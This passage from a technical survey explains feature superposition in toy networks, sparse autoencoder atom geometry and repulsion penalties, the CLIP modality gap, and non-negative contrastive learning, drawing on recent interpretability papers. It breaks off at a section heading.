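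Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on the sparsity S. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the top two. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal (exactly opposite) pairs. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

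When S is close to 1, most inputs that contain anything at all contain a single active feature. Suppose only feature i is active. Output j should then be zero, but it is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ). If the features are equally important, all directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, the loss on such inputs is proportional to

Σ max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

summed over all ordered pairs of different features. This is an energy of points on a sphere, much like that of Thomson's electrons, except that two directions stop repelling each other once they are 90 degrees apart. Beyond that angle the reading is negative, and the ReLU removes it. The m dimensions can therefore hold 2m features as antipodal pairs without any interference, as long as only one is active at a time. If both members of a pair are active, they partly cancel and the network misreads both, which is why the arrangement pays only for sparse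 features.

A fifth direction in the plane must be within 90 degrees of another. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.309, and each of the five features interferes with two neighbours, so the energy is 10 × 0.309² = 0.95. Keeping two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth feature gives a loss of 1 in the same units, because the network does not represent that feature at all. The pentagon is therefore slightly better, even with zero biases. Trained networks improve on it by using small negative biases, which cut off weak positive readings, and slightly longer vectors, which compensate for the biases.

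### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measure crowding by feature dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has D = 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the sum is 1 + 1, so D = 1/2. In a pentagon, the other four directions lie at 72, 72, 144 and 144 degrees. The sum is

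1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5,

so D = 2/5, and five such features fill exactly two dimensions.

(Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, warns that D can equal 1 for a feature that the network has practically dropped. That is a property of Bal's version of the formula, which does not scale Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator. In the original version, D tends to zero as Wᵢ shrinks, provided that other stored features overlap with its direction.)

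In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, D, the fraction of a dimension each feature gets, clustered at a few values: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. The features had formed small shapes in orthogonal subspaces instead of spreading evenly over one large sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neatness is partly peculiar to the toy model.

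*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why such groups form. The dimensionalities of all features can add up to at most m. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total came close to this limit. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the total equals m, every Wᵢ is an eigenvector of the matrix F = WWᵀ. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features divide into groups that do not interfere with one another. Within a group, the directions form a tight frame, meaning they cover every direction of the group's subspace equally.

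Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" are opposite each other on a line perpendicular to it. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the line. For unit vectors, D is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so it is 2/3 for the features in the plane and 1/2 for those on the line. A sparse autoencoder would at best return the five directions, but it would not show that they belong to two games.

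The eigenvalues do not always reveal the grouping. Two triangles in perpendicular planes both have eigenvalue 3/2, so they look like one group of six features until the angles between the features are checked. At high sparsity, some features in the toy runs also spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed that features fill the available capacity only in toy models.

### The Welch bound

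The matrix F also shows how far apart a large set of directions can be. For N unit vectors in m dimensions, F has m eigenvalues that add up to N. The sum of all squared cosines, including each vector's cosine with itself, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when all eigenvalues are N/m, so it is at least N²/m. Removing the N self-pairs and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining ones shows that the mean squared cosine is at least

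(N − m) / (m(N − 1)).

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use this form of the bound, which goes back to a 1974 result by Welch. The largest squared cosine cannot be below the mean, so the coherence is at least the square root of the same expression. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the DINOv2 dictionary in a later section, this is

√(31,232 / (768 × 31,999)) ≈ 0.036.

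A set of directions reaches this bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine.

Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, only 2.5% above the minimum, so forcing them apart can barely lower the average. It can still improve the worst case, since the closest pair among 32,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.21, six times the lower bound.

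### Correlated features and helpful interference

The comparison with electrons depends on features occurring independently and mostly one at a time. Words in a text do not occur independently. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Elhage and colleagues tested simple sets of correlated features. Their networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. With still less room, the networks merged a correlated pair into a single direction.

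In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with correlations from real text. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into about 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words each chunk contained. Each word is a feature with the value 1 if it appears in the chunk and 0 if it doesn't, so the true features are known. They then trained the toy model on these records, with and without the ReLU.

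For feature i, the output before the ReLU is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other features. If these occur independently of feature i, the sum is noise. If they tend to occur together with it, the sum is evidence that it is present. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.4 and a dot product of 0.3 with both "December" and "Santa". With a zero bias, its reading is only 0.4 when it occurs alone but reaches the correct value of 1 when all three words occur. If "December" occurs alone, the false reading for "Christmas" is 0.3, which a negative bias can push below zero for the ReLU to remove.

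Relying on correlations also requires smaller weights. A network that stores 10,000 words and filters out the interference needs vectors of about unit length, so their squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the network instead projects the words onto the m main directions of variation in the data, the total is only m. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection, especially when m is small.

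The months of the year show the resulting geometry. January occurs more often with December and February than with August. In a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. None of these directions were perpendicular, but a decoder without a ReLU could still recover 98% of the variance in the months.

Words related to the Beatles provide the most direct evidence that interference helps. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only active word, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real chunks, the network explained more than half of the variance in each of these words. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks that contained "Beatles".

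Prieto and colleagues also found clusters of related words, such as names and sports terms. The clusters were distinct in 200 dimensions, faded in 800 and reappeared with weight decay. The evidence for them is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, which can distort distances.

Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. In one with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Adding dimensions also removes the circles and clusters at different rates. As Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals were still in order.

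A circle can also form without any correlations in the data. Networks trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle because the calculation uses sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative positions of US cities, and it learned a map even though every pair of cities occurred together equally often. So the shape alone is not enough to tell why some directions are close.

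### Feature absorption and repulsion between atoms

A sparse autoencoder may place its atoms close together even when the true feature directions are far apart. Suppose one feature represents words that start with E and another represents the word "elephant". Both features are present in "elephant", but the autoencoder can represent the word with one active atom instead of two by adding the E direction to the "elephant" atom and leaving the general E atom off. This is called feature absorption. The atom for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific atom already includes that concept's direction. Anyone monitoring the general atom would miss those examples.

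*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four atoms. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. If the directions of those two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the absorbing atom points along their sum and has a cosine of 0.71 with the atom for the more general feature.

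Similarly, an autoencoder may use one atom for "red square" where the network has separate features for "red" and "square". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first and found that many split into combinations of simpler, often interpretable parts.

OrtSAE is a sparse autoencoder whose training pushes atoms apart to prevent both problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, divide the atoms at random into chunks at each training step. Within a chunk C, the penalty is the average over atoms i of

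( max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )²,

where the maximum runs over the other atoms j in C. They average this over all chunks, multiply it by 0.25 and add it to the usual loss. The penalty acts only on each atom's nearest neighbour in its chunk. It uses the signed cosine, so two opposite atoms do not normally repel each other, although they would count as coherent.

Comparing all 65,536 atoms with each other would take about 4.3 billion cosines. Splitting them into eight chunks of 8,192 and comparing atoms only within each chunk takes an eighth as many, and at a fixed chunk size the number of cosines grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. A version that computes the penalty at every fifth step took longer to train than the standard autoencoder, by 11% with eight chunks and 4% with 64. Smaller chunks weaken the repulsion, because an atom's nearest neighbour is less likely to be in the same chunk.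 Going from 4 chunks to 64 raised the average cosine between nearest neighbours from 0.10 to 0.20.

The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, with about 70 active atoms per input. BatchTopK is a standard sparse autoencoder. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smaller ones learn general concepts.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
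|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Average cosine with nearest atom | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |

The reduction in absorption is the strongest result, because the test does not depend on the angles between atoms. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how the test finds the atoms that best detect a word's first letter and counts the cases they miss. OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half here and by 65% at layer 12. But Matryoshka had far less absorption than OrtSAE, even though its atoms were slightly closer together, so distance between atoms is not the main thing that prevents absorption.

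The composition score is weaker evidence. It measures how well a second autoencoder can rebuild the atoms from a smaller set of shared parts. Random directions would also be hard to rebuild this way, so a low score does not prove that the atoms are meaningful. *Tree SAE* instead measures composition by the average cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbor, which is almost exactly what OrtSAE's penalty reduces.

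Near-duplicate atoms become less common with OrtSAE. Its average nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.112, close to the 0.09 expected of 65,536 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also report 9% more distinct features, a figure based on the 9% of OrtSAE's atoms that had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK atom. By the same test, 1.5% of BatchTopK's atoms had no match in OrtSAE.

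OrtSAE's atoms were no easier to interpret. A language model wrote descriptions of atoms from all three kinds of autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict when the atoms would be active, and its predictions were about equally accurate for each kind. OrtSAE also did no better on RAVEL, a test that changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same.

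### Steering with nearly perpendicular atoms

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did find an improvement in steering, but they changed the language model as well as the autoencoder. They fine-tuned an autoencoder with a penalty on the squared dot products between all pairs of atoms, estimated at each step from 1,024 randomly chosen atoms. They then froze the atoms, inserted the autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and trained the model on mathematics problems with the autoencoder in place.

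For the test, they found atoms for 12 male first names and used 30 word problems about men. Whenever the atom for a problem's name became active, they switched it off and added the atom for another name. With the strongest penalty, the replacement name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

The evidence that other features remained undisturbed is less clear. After a swap, the answers kept 77.3% of the original text with the strongest penalty, 76.3% with no penalty, and 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties. A measure of which atoms were active also improved only with the strongest penalty. Unchanged accuracy is a weak test of side effects, because the name of the person in a problem does not affect the answer.

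Repulsion between atoms also does not ensure that an atom can both detect and steer a feature. In a sparse autoencoder, an atom's activation is never negative, so if two features are antipodal, the atom for one lies along the line of the other but never activates for it. In a toy experiment, Bal found five antipodal pairs in which an atom could steer a feature but could not detect it. The usual check accepts such an atom as a match because it uses the absolute cosine.

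### When related concepts should be close

The argument against these penalties is that the network itself may have placed some directions close together. In the "elephant" example, the true directions are perpendicular and the autoencoder's atoms are wrong, so repulsion corrects them. But the directions for the months in Prieto and colleagues' network are close together, and repulsion would move their atoms away from the directions the network uses. The penalty acts the same way in both cases because it depends only on the angles between atoms.

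Suppose the true directions for January and February are 60 degrees apart, and a penalty forces their atoms 90 degrees apart by moving each one outwards by 15 degrees. An input that contains only January then has a cosine of 0.97 with its own atom and 0.26 with February's. The autoencoder must either activate February's atom as well or leave a squared error of 7%. Steering along the new January atom would affect February less than before, but partly because that atom no longer matches the network's direction for January.

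OrtSAE's explained variance falls only slightly, from 0.843 to 0.836, which suggests that such distortion is limited on average, though a few related concepts could still be seriously distorted. Miller and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their language model adapts to the separated atoms, but their result describes the retrained model, not the original. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their word data to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Because the true directions in that data are known, researchers could check which atoms a penalty corrects and which it distorts.

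Several methods repel atoms more selectively:

- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies an orthogonality penalty only to top-level concepts, such as "dog", and leaves the more specific atoms below them free. The penalty also reduced the number of atoms that never became active.
- *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects atoms one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. This favours right angles between levels of a hierarchy while allowing related concepts on the same level to overlap.
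- *C²R* (2026) argues that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can destroy rare features too early in training. Its own penalty depends on how strongly similar atoms are activated, and combining it with OrtSAE improved the results further.

### What forced spreading leaves unchanged

Repulsion can make interference more even, but the Welch bound limits how far it can reduce the total. Steering one unit along one of N unit directions in m dimensions changes the readings along the others, and the squares of these changes sum to at least N/m − 1 on average. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum is 40.7, while random directions give 41.7. At best, with the interference spread evenly, every other reading changes by about 0.036. Without such spreading, most changes may be smaller, but the readings for a few closely related concepts may change by 0.3 or more.

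Spreading features apart therefore protects against the worst interference, but it does not change how many features share the available dimensions. In the toy model, the number of features stored depends on the network's width and the data's sparsity. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time. Networks below a critical width stored only some of the features, while wider ones stored them all. The critical width grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features. At every width tested, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

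## CLIP: separated images and text, and the concepts extracted from them

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, places images and captions on the same hypersphere. It has one encoder for images and another for text, both trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The loss pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from other captions, yet images and captions end up in separate regions of the sphere. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, a modality being a kind of data such as images or text. A similar division appears in sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's embeddings, where most atoms respond to only one modality.

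### A loss that compares only images with captions

For a batch of N pairs, let uₙ be the embedding of image n and vₙ that of its caption, both of length 1. CLIP's loss, which Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, write out in full, is

−(1/N) Σₙ [ log( exp(uₙ·vₙ/τ) / Σₘ exp(uₙ·vₘ/τ) ) + log( exp(uₙ·vₙ/τ) / Σₘ exp(uₘ·vₙ/τ) ) ].

CLIP's loss is InfoNCE applied twice, once to pick the right caption for each image in the batch and once to pick the right image for each caption. Unlike SimCLR's loss, it never compares two unrelated images, so it constrains distances within a modality only indirectly. If two captions each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same image, their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.82 to 1.

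In theory, minimising this loss removes the gap between image and text embeddings. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) extends Wang and Isola's theorem to two encoders. With unlimited data and encoders that can place points anywhere on the sphere, the loss is lowest only when each image's embedding coincides with its caption's and both modalities cover the sphere uniformly.

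Trained models are far from this ideal. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured an average cosine of only 0.283 between photographs and the names of the objects they show, compared with 0.185 for random names. This small difference is enough to favor the right name because CLIP's temperature falls to 0.01 during training. At that temperature, a difference of 0.098 makes the right name about 18,000 times as probable as a wrong one, rather than the 1.1 times it would be at a temperature of 1.

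CLIP's image embeddings are crowded together, and so are its text embeddings. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the mean embedding, which is 0 when the embeddings are spread uniformly and 1 when they all sit at a single point. On a set of everyday photographs with questions about them, the length was 0.69 for images and 0.85 for text. Squaring these lengths gives the average cosine between two random images, 0.48, and between two random texts, 0.73. For chest X-rays, the length was 0.97.

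### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues described the gap in 2022 and traced it to the start of training. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. Training does not bring these cones together.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested whether the gap requires the encoders to start with different cones. They gave two identical encoders the same starting weights and trained them as separate networks on two altered copies of each handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. Their centres ended 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures above about 0.09, the centres were only about 0.07 apart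 and the classifier did no better than chance. So a gap can arise even when both encoders start with the same cone and receive the same kind of data.

Yi and colleagues also argue against cones as the cause of the separation between images and text. They prove that if each modality's embeddings lie in a cone of fixed width that extends in all dimensions, the loss is lowest when the cones share a centre. The proof covers only the loss terms of the pair at the two centres.

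Mager and colleagues instead attribute the separation of images and text to low temperature combined with pairs that the encoders cannot match correctly. When a wrong caption is closer to an image than the right one, the loss is roughly the difference between the two cosines, divided by the temperature τ. Moving all the cosines closer together reduces this loss without changing their order.

A simple model shows how a gap achieves this. Suppose every image embedding is √(1−s²)a + sw and every caption embedding is √(1−s²)b + sw. The unit vectors a and b are the same for all images and all captions respectively, and w is a unit vector at right angles to both that represents the content. The cosine between an image and a caption with content w′ is then

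(1−s²) a·b + s² w·w′.

The first term is the same for every pair, so it cancels from both fractions in the loss. This leaves the loss for the content alone at a temperature of τ/s². With s² = 0.3, a temperature of 0.01 is equivalent to about 0.033 for the content.

If an image has one wrong caption that is closer to it in content than the right caption by 0.05, the gap lowers the image's loss from 5.0 to 1.7 at a temperature of 0.01. If the right caption is closer by 0.5, the loss stays practically zero. At a temperature of 1, the same gap lowers the first loss only from 0.72 to 0.70 and raises the second from 0.47 to 0.62. A gap is therefore worthwhile only when the temperature is low and some pairs are hard to match. Mager and colleagues summarise an experiment by Liang and colleagues that agrees with this. With mismatched pairs in the data, moving the modalities together raised the loss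 at low temperatures, but not when the temperature was higher or the mismatched pairs were removed.

In the simple model, the angle between a and b has no effect on the loss, so nothing pulls the two modalities together. The model does not explain why encoders that start in the same place move apart.

Yi and colleagues call dimensional collapse the true origin of the gap. They found that CLIP's image and caption embeddings each leave some dimensions unused, and that the two subspaces overlap only partly. For a simplified case in which each modality lacks one dimension, they prove that the angle between the modalities' centres shrinks only to the smallest angle allowed between the two subspaces. The simple model above has this form, since the images never vary along b or the captions along a. But the theorem assumes that the subspaces differ and doesn't explain why training makes them differ.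 Low temperature may be part of the reason.

In the last explanation, proposed by Schrodi and colleagues in 2025, the gap arises because images and captions carry unequal amounts of information. A photograph of a kitchen shows many details that its caption leaves out. According to Mistretta and colleagues, the same study found that as few as two coordinates can separate the modalities perfectly. The twin-encoder experiment shows that a gap can arise without unequal information. Unequal information may still contribute in CLIP, because the embedding of an image with several different captions cannot coincide with all of theirs, and vague captions make mistakes unavoidable.

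### What happens when the gap closes

Mistretta and colleagues closed the gap between images and text by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, at a temperature of 1. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning at 0.01. They then searched five image collections, including ones of birds, cars and buildings, for images of the same thing as a query image. Mean average precision, which is 100 when all the relevant images rank first, was 27.0 at a temperature of 1 and 39.3 at 0.01.

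They also replaced each query with the text embedding of an invented word, chosen so that its embedding is as close as possible to the image's. At 0.01, this raised the score to 40.2, even though the invented word cannot contain more information than the image. At 1, it lowered the score to 24.2. Closing the gap therefore removed the advantage of comparing images with text, but the model was worse overall.

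Temperature affects much besides the gap, including which neighbours repel each other most strongly. Mager and colleagues separated the gap's effects from temperature's other effects with a loss called xNCE, which swaps some image and caption embeddings within the batch. The loss therefore also compares images with images and captions with captions, so moving the modalities apart no longer reduces all the similarities between mismatched items. The table shows CLIP models they fine-tuned on COCO. "Objects" is the mean average precision of linear probes for 80 kinds of object in the image embeddings.

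| Loss | Gap between centres | Objects | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet class, no further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 18.2 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 70.5 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Added alignment and uniformity terms | 0.12 | 60.0 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 17.9 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 28.9 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

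With 1% of the embeddings swapped, the gap shrank by more than four fifths and retrieval was unchanged, so closing the gap does not have to cause the poor retrieval seen at high temperature. Closing the gap also did not help the probes identify objects. They scored about 18 both with the gap and with most of it gone. The probes did much better at high temperature and with the added alignment and uniformity terms. Part of the difference may come from how the probes learn, because embeddings packed into a narrow cone differ only slightly and a probe needs large weights to use such differences.

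The same caution applies to a result by Restrepo and colleagues, who left CLIP unchanged and shifted its image and text embeddings towards each other by a fraction of the distance between their means. They then rescaled the embeddings to length 1 and trained linear probes on both types together. Closing part of the gap consistently improved the probes, but closing all of it sometimes made them slightly worse. A constant shift adds no information, and a probe can cancel it with its own constant term, so the gains must come from the rescaling or from easier training.

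### Scoring how focused an atom is

To measure how well an SAE separates concepts in CLIP, Pach and colleagues devised a monosemanticity score. It is high when the images that activate an atom resemble each other. For a given atom, let aₙ be its activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across a large set of images. A separate encoder, DINOv2, provides the cosine sₙₘ between images n and m. The score is the weighted average

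Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but the paper describes a weighted average, and a rarely active atom could not otherwise score near 1.)

Suppose an atom is fully active on two parrot photographs whose cosine with each other is 0.8, and half active on a photograph of a ruler whose cosine with each parrot photograph is 0.1. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.45. Without the ruler, it would be 0.8.

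The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two neurons' scores were within 0.1 of each other to 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

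An SAE normally has many more atoms than the layer has neurons, and this alone could make the atoms more specialised. Pach and colleagues therefore also trained an SAE with as many atoms as neurons. About 90% of its atoms scored higher than the original neurons of CLIP's last layer. The best atom scored 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. Widening the dictionary raised the top score to 1.00, but typical scores fell beyond four times the original width.

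The original neurons are a weak baseline for two reasons. CLIP's loss gives the final embedding no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates need not carry meaning. The rescaling also puts neurons that vary around zero at a disadvantage. It gives an average image a weight near 0.5, so the score mostly reflects how similar all the images are to each other, whatever the neuron's strongest images show. An atom that is zero on most images doesn't have this problem. The section on DINOv2 covers further difficulties with comparing scores between encoders.

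A high score also doesn't show which part of the images activates the atom. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out that a "dog" atom may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. When they shifted the crop of an image slightly, some atoms stayed active on the same visual details, while others moved unpredictably and seemed to depend on the whole scene.

Pach and colleagues tested steering with LLaVA, a system in which a language model answers questions about images encoded by CLIP. They inserted an SAE after the 22nd layer of the image encoder and fixed one atom's activation at a chosen value for every part of the image. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising the activation of a "pencil" atom gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Setting a "knife" atom to a negative value removed the knives from a description of a chopping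 board but left the strawberries.

In a larger test, LLaVA described a white image in one word while each of 1,000 atoms was raised in turn. The average CLIP similarity between the word and the atom's most activating images rose from 0.212 to 0.259, about half the difference in similarity between random and correct class names. The test does not measure side effects on other concepts, and it provides little evidence about the modality gap because the language model takes its input from an earlier layer of the image encoder and never uses CLIP's caption embeddings.

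### Atoms that respond to one modality

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the shared image and caption embedding spaces of CLIP and three other models. They divided each atom's average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on text. A ratio of 1 means the atom responds only to images, and 0 means it responds only to text. In all four models, the ratios clustered at 0 and 1, and they did so more strongly when atoms with higher average activation were given more weight.

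The most active atoms are reproducible. In one of the models, 512 of the 4,096 atoms accounted for 99% of all activation. Across five random starting points, the average cosine between matched atoms was 0.92 for these 512 but only 0.16 for the whole dictionary. Atoms for rare concepts such as "yaks" were among the unstable ones.

Image atoms and text atoms can still be linked. Papadimitriou and colleagues give each pair a bridge score, which is the cosine similarity between the two atoms multiplied by how strongly they activate together on matching images and captions. An image atom for surfboards, for instance, has high bridge scores with a group of text atoms for related descriptions. Steering across modalities would therefore require groups of linked atoms instead of a single shared one.

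Many of these atoms point in directions that hardly distinguish images from text. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used each atom's direction to classify modality, a substantial number did little better than chance. Such an atom can still respond to only one modality because the SAE enforces sparsity by keeping only the highest activations. Suppose a "dog" atom's activation is 0.30 for photographs of dogs and 0.26 for captions about dogs, and the cut-off is 0.28. The atom then responds only to the photographs, although the two values are nearly the same.

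### Whether the gap or the autoencoder causes the split

Images and text can share concepts even when a gap separates them. In the simple model above, images and captions represent their content w along the same directions and differ only by a constant. An SAE that subtracts a separate constant from each modality would receive identical data from both. A standard SAE subtracts the same constant from both, so it must use some atoms to reconstruct the difference. This may be why Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the atoms that separate the modalities perfectly tend to be very active.

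Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, argue that SAE training is partly responsible for the split between image and text atoms. They prove that if matching embeddings have positive cosines and a completely split dictionary can represent them, a larger dictionary exists in which every matching pair shares an active atom. But the larger dictionary may need one extra atom for every training pair, which would make it of little use as a list of concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives more practical evidence by showing that, in the same kind of embeddings, an SAE that picks atoms one at a time first captures what is specific to each modality and then finds shared concepts such as "zebra".

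The method that Kaushik and colleagues propose comes close to closing the gap first, because it learns a separate constant for images and for captions. It also hides parts of the code at random during training and adds a penalty,

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²),

where z and w here are the atom activations for an image and its caption. If both activate the same atom at strength 1, the penalty is 1.41. If they activate different atoms, it is 2. Kaushik and colleagues report more shared atoms and fewer inactive ones, but the combined result does not show how much the separate constants contributed.

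The concept directions themselves also appear to differ between images and text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then paired atoms that were active together on matching inputs. Even strongly correlated atoms usually pointed in different directions. The two atoms for "baseball" had a cosine of 0.58, or about 55 degrees. Each SAE can subtract its own constant, so a constant gap between image and text embeddings should not produce this difference. Some of it may still be noise from the SAEs' random initialization.

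Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a gap, at least one concept has different directions in images and text. They count any average cosine below 1 between matching pairs as a gap, and they assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, with no constant difference between modalities. The simple model has a gap even though its content directions are identical, so the proof doesn't settle whether CLIP's concept directions differ between images and text.

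If a concept's image and text directions differ, a split dictionary represents them accurately. Lee and colleagues show that an SAE with enough atoms reconstructs such data best by giving each concept one image atom and one text atom. Merging the two "baseball" atoms into their average direction would lose 21% of the squared length of each. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the separate SAEs and then pair their atoms one-to-one to maximize the total correlation. The table shows their results for CLIP, using atom activations instead of embeddings for retrieval and classification.

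| SAE | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the penalty of Kaushik and colleagues | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching also helped with steering. For each of 80 objects, Lee and colleagues used captions to find a text atom, then added the matched image atom to the embeddings of photographs that lacked the object. The photographs nearest to the altered embeddings contained the object more often than with the shared SAEs. So an atom that responds to one modality can still help steer the other if its counterpart is known.

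Both causes therefore seem to contribute, but their relative importance is unknown. No one seems to have run the direct test, which would train the same kind of SAE on CLIP before and after closing the gap. The xNCE models would suit this test well because their retrieval hardly changes. Each model would need its own SAE, since fine-tuning can make an old dictionary useless. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the original features remained, and the old SAE reconstructed the new representations worse than a vector of zeros would. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids a separate SAE by making CLIP's own features sparse during training, and these features respond to both images and text.

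## Non-negative contrastive learning and Sparse CLIP

Sparse autoencoders are used to find interpretable directions after an encoder has been trained. Training could instead make the encoder's own coordinates interpretable if it fixed the axes. One way to fix them is to require the embedding's coordinates to be non-negative while keeping the repulsion between inputs. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works and tests it on SimCLR. Sparse CLIP applies the same constraint to images and captions.

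### Contrastive learning as matrix factorisation

The argument is simplest for the spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen and colleagues introduced in 2021:

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

Here x⁺ is the partner of x and x⁻ is a random input. The first term pulls the embeddings of partners together, and the second pushes the embeddings of unrelated inputs apart until they are perpendicular. The embeddings need not have length 1.

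An encoder that minimises the loss also factorises a table A, which has one row and one column for every possible altered image. The entry for x and x′ is P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), where P(x, x′) is the probability that training draws the two as partners. If F is the matrix whose rows are √P(x) f(x), the factorisation error is ‖A − FFᵀ‖². Expanding the square gives three terms for each pair of images: a constant, −2P(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′), and P(x)P(x′)(f(x)·f(x′))². Summed over all pairs, the last two are the attraction and repulsion terms of the loss, so the loss and the factorisation error differ only by a constant.

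FFᵀ contains only dot products between embeddings, so rotating all the embeddings together leaves the error unchanged, as with other contrastive losses. But the entries of A come from probabilities and are never negative, which suggests requiring F to have no negative entries either. Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that factorising photographs of faces under this restriction yields recognisable parts of a face.

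### A 45-degree rotation

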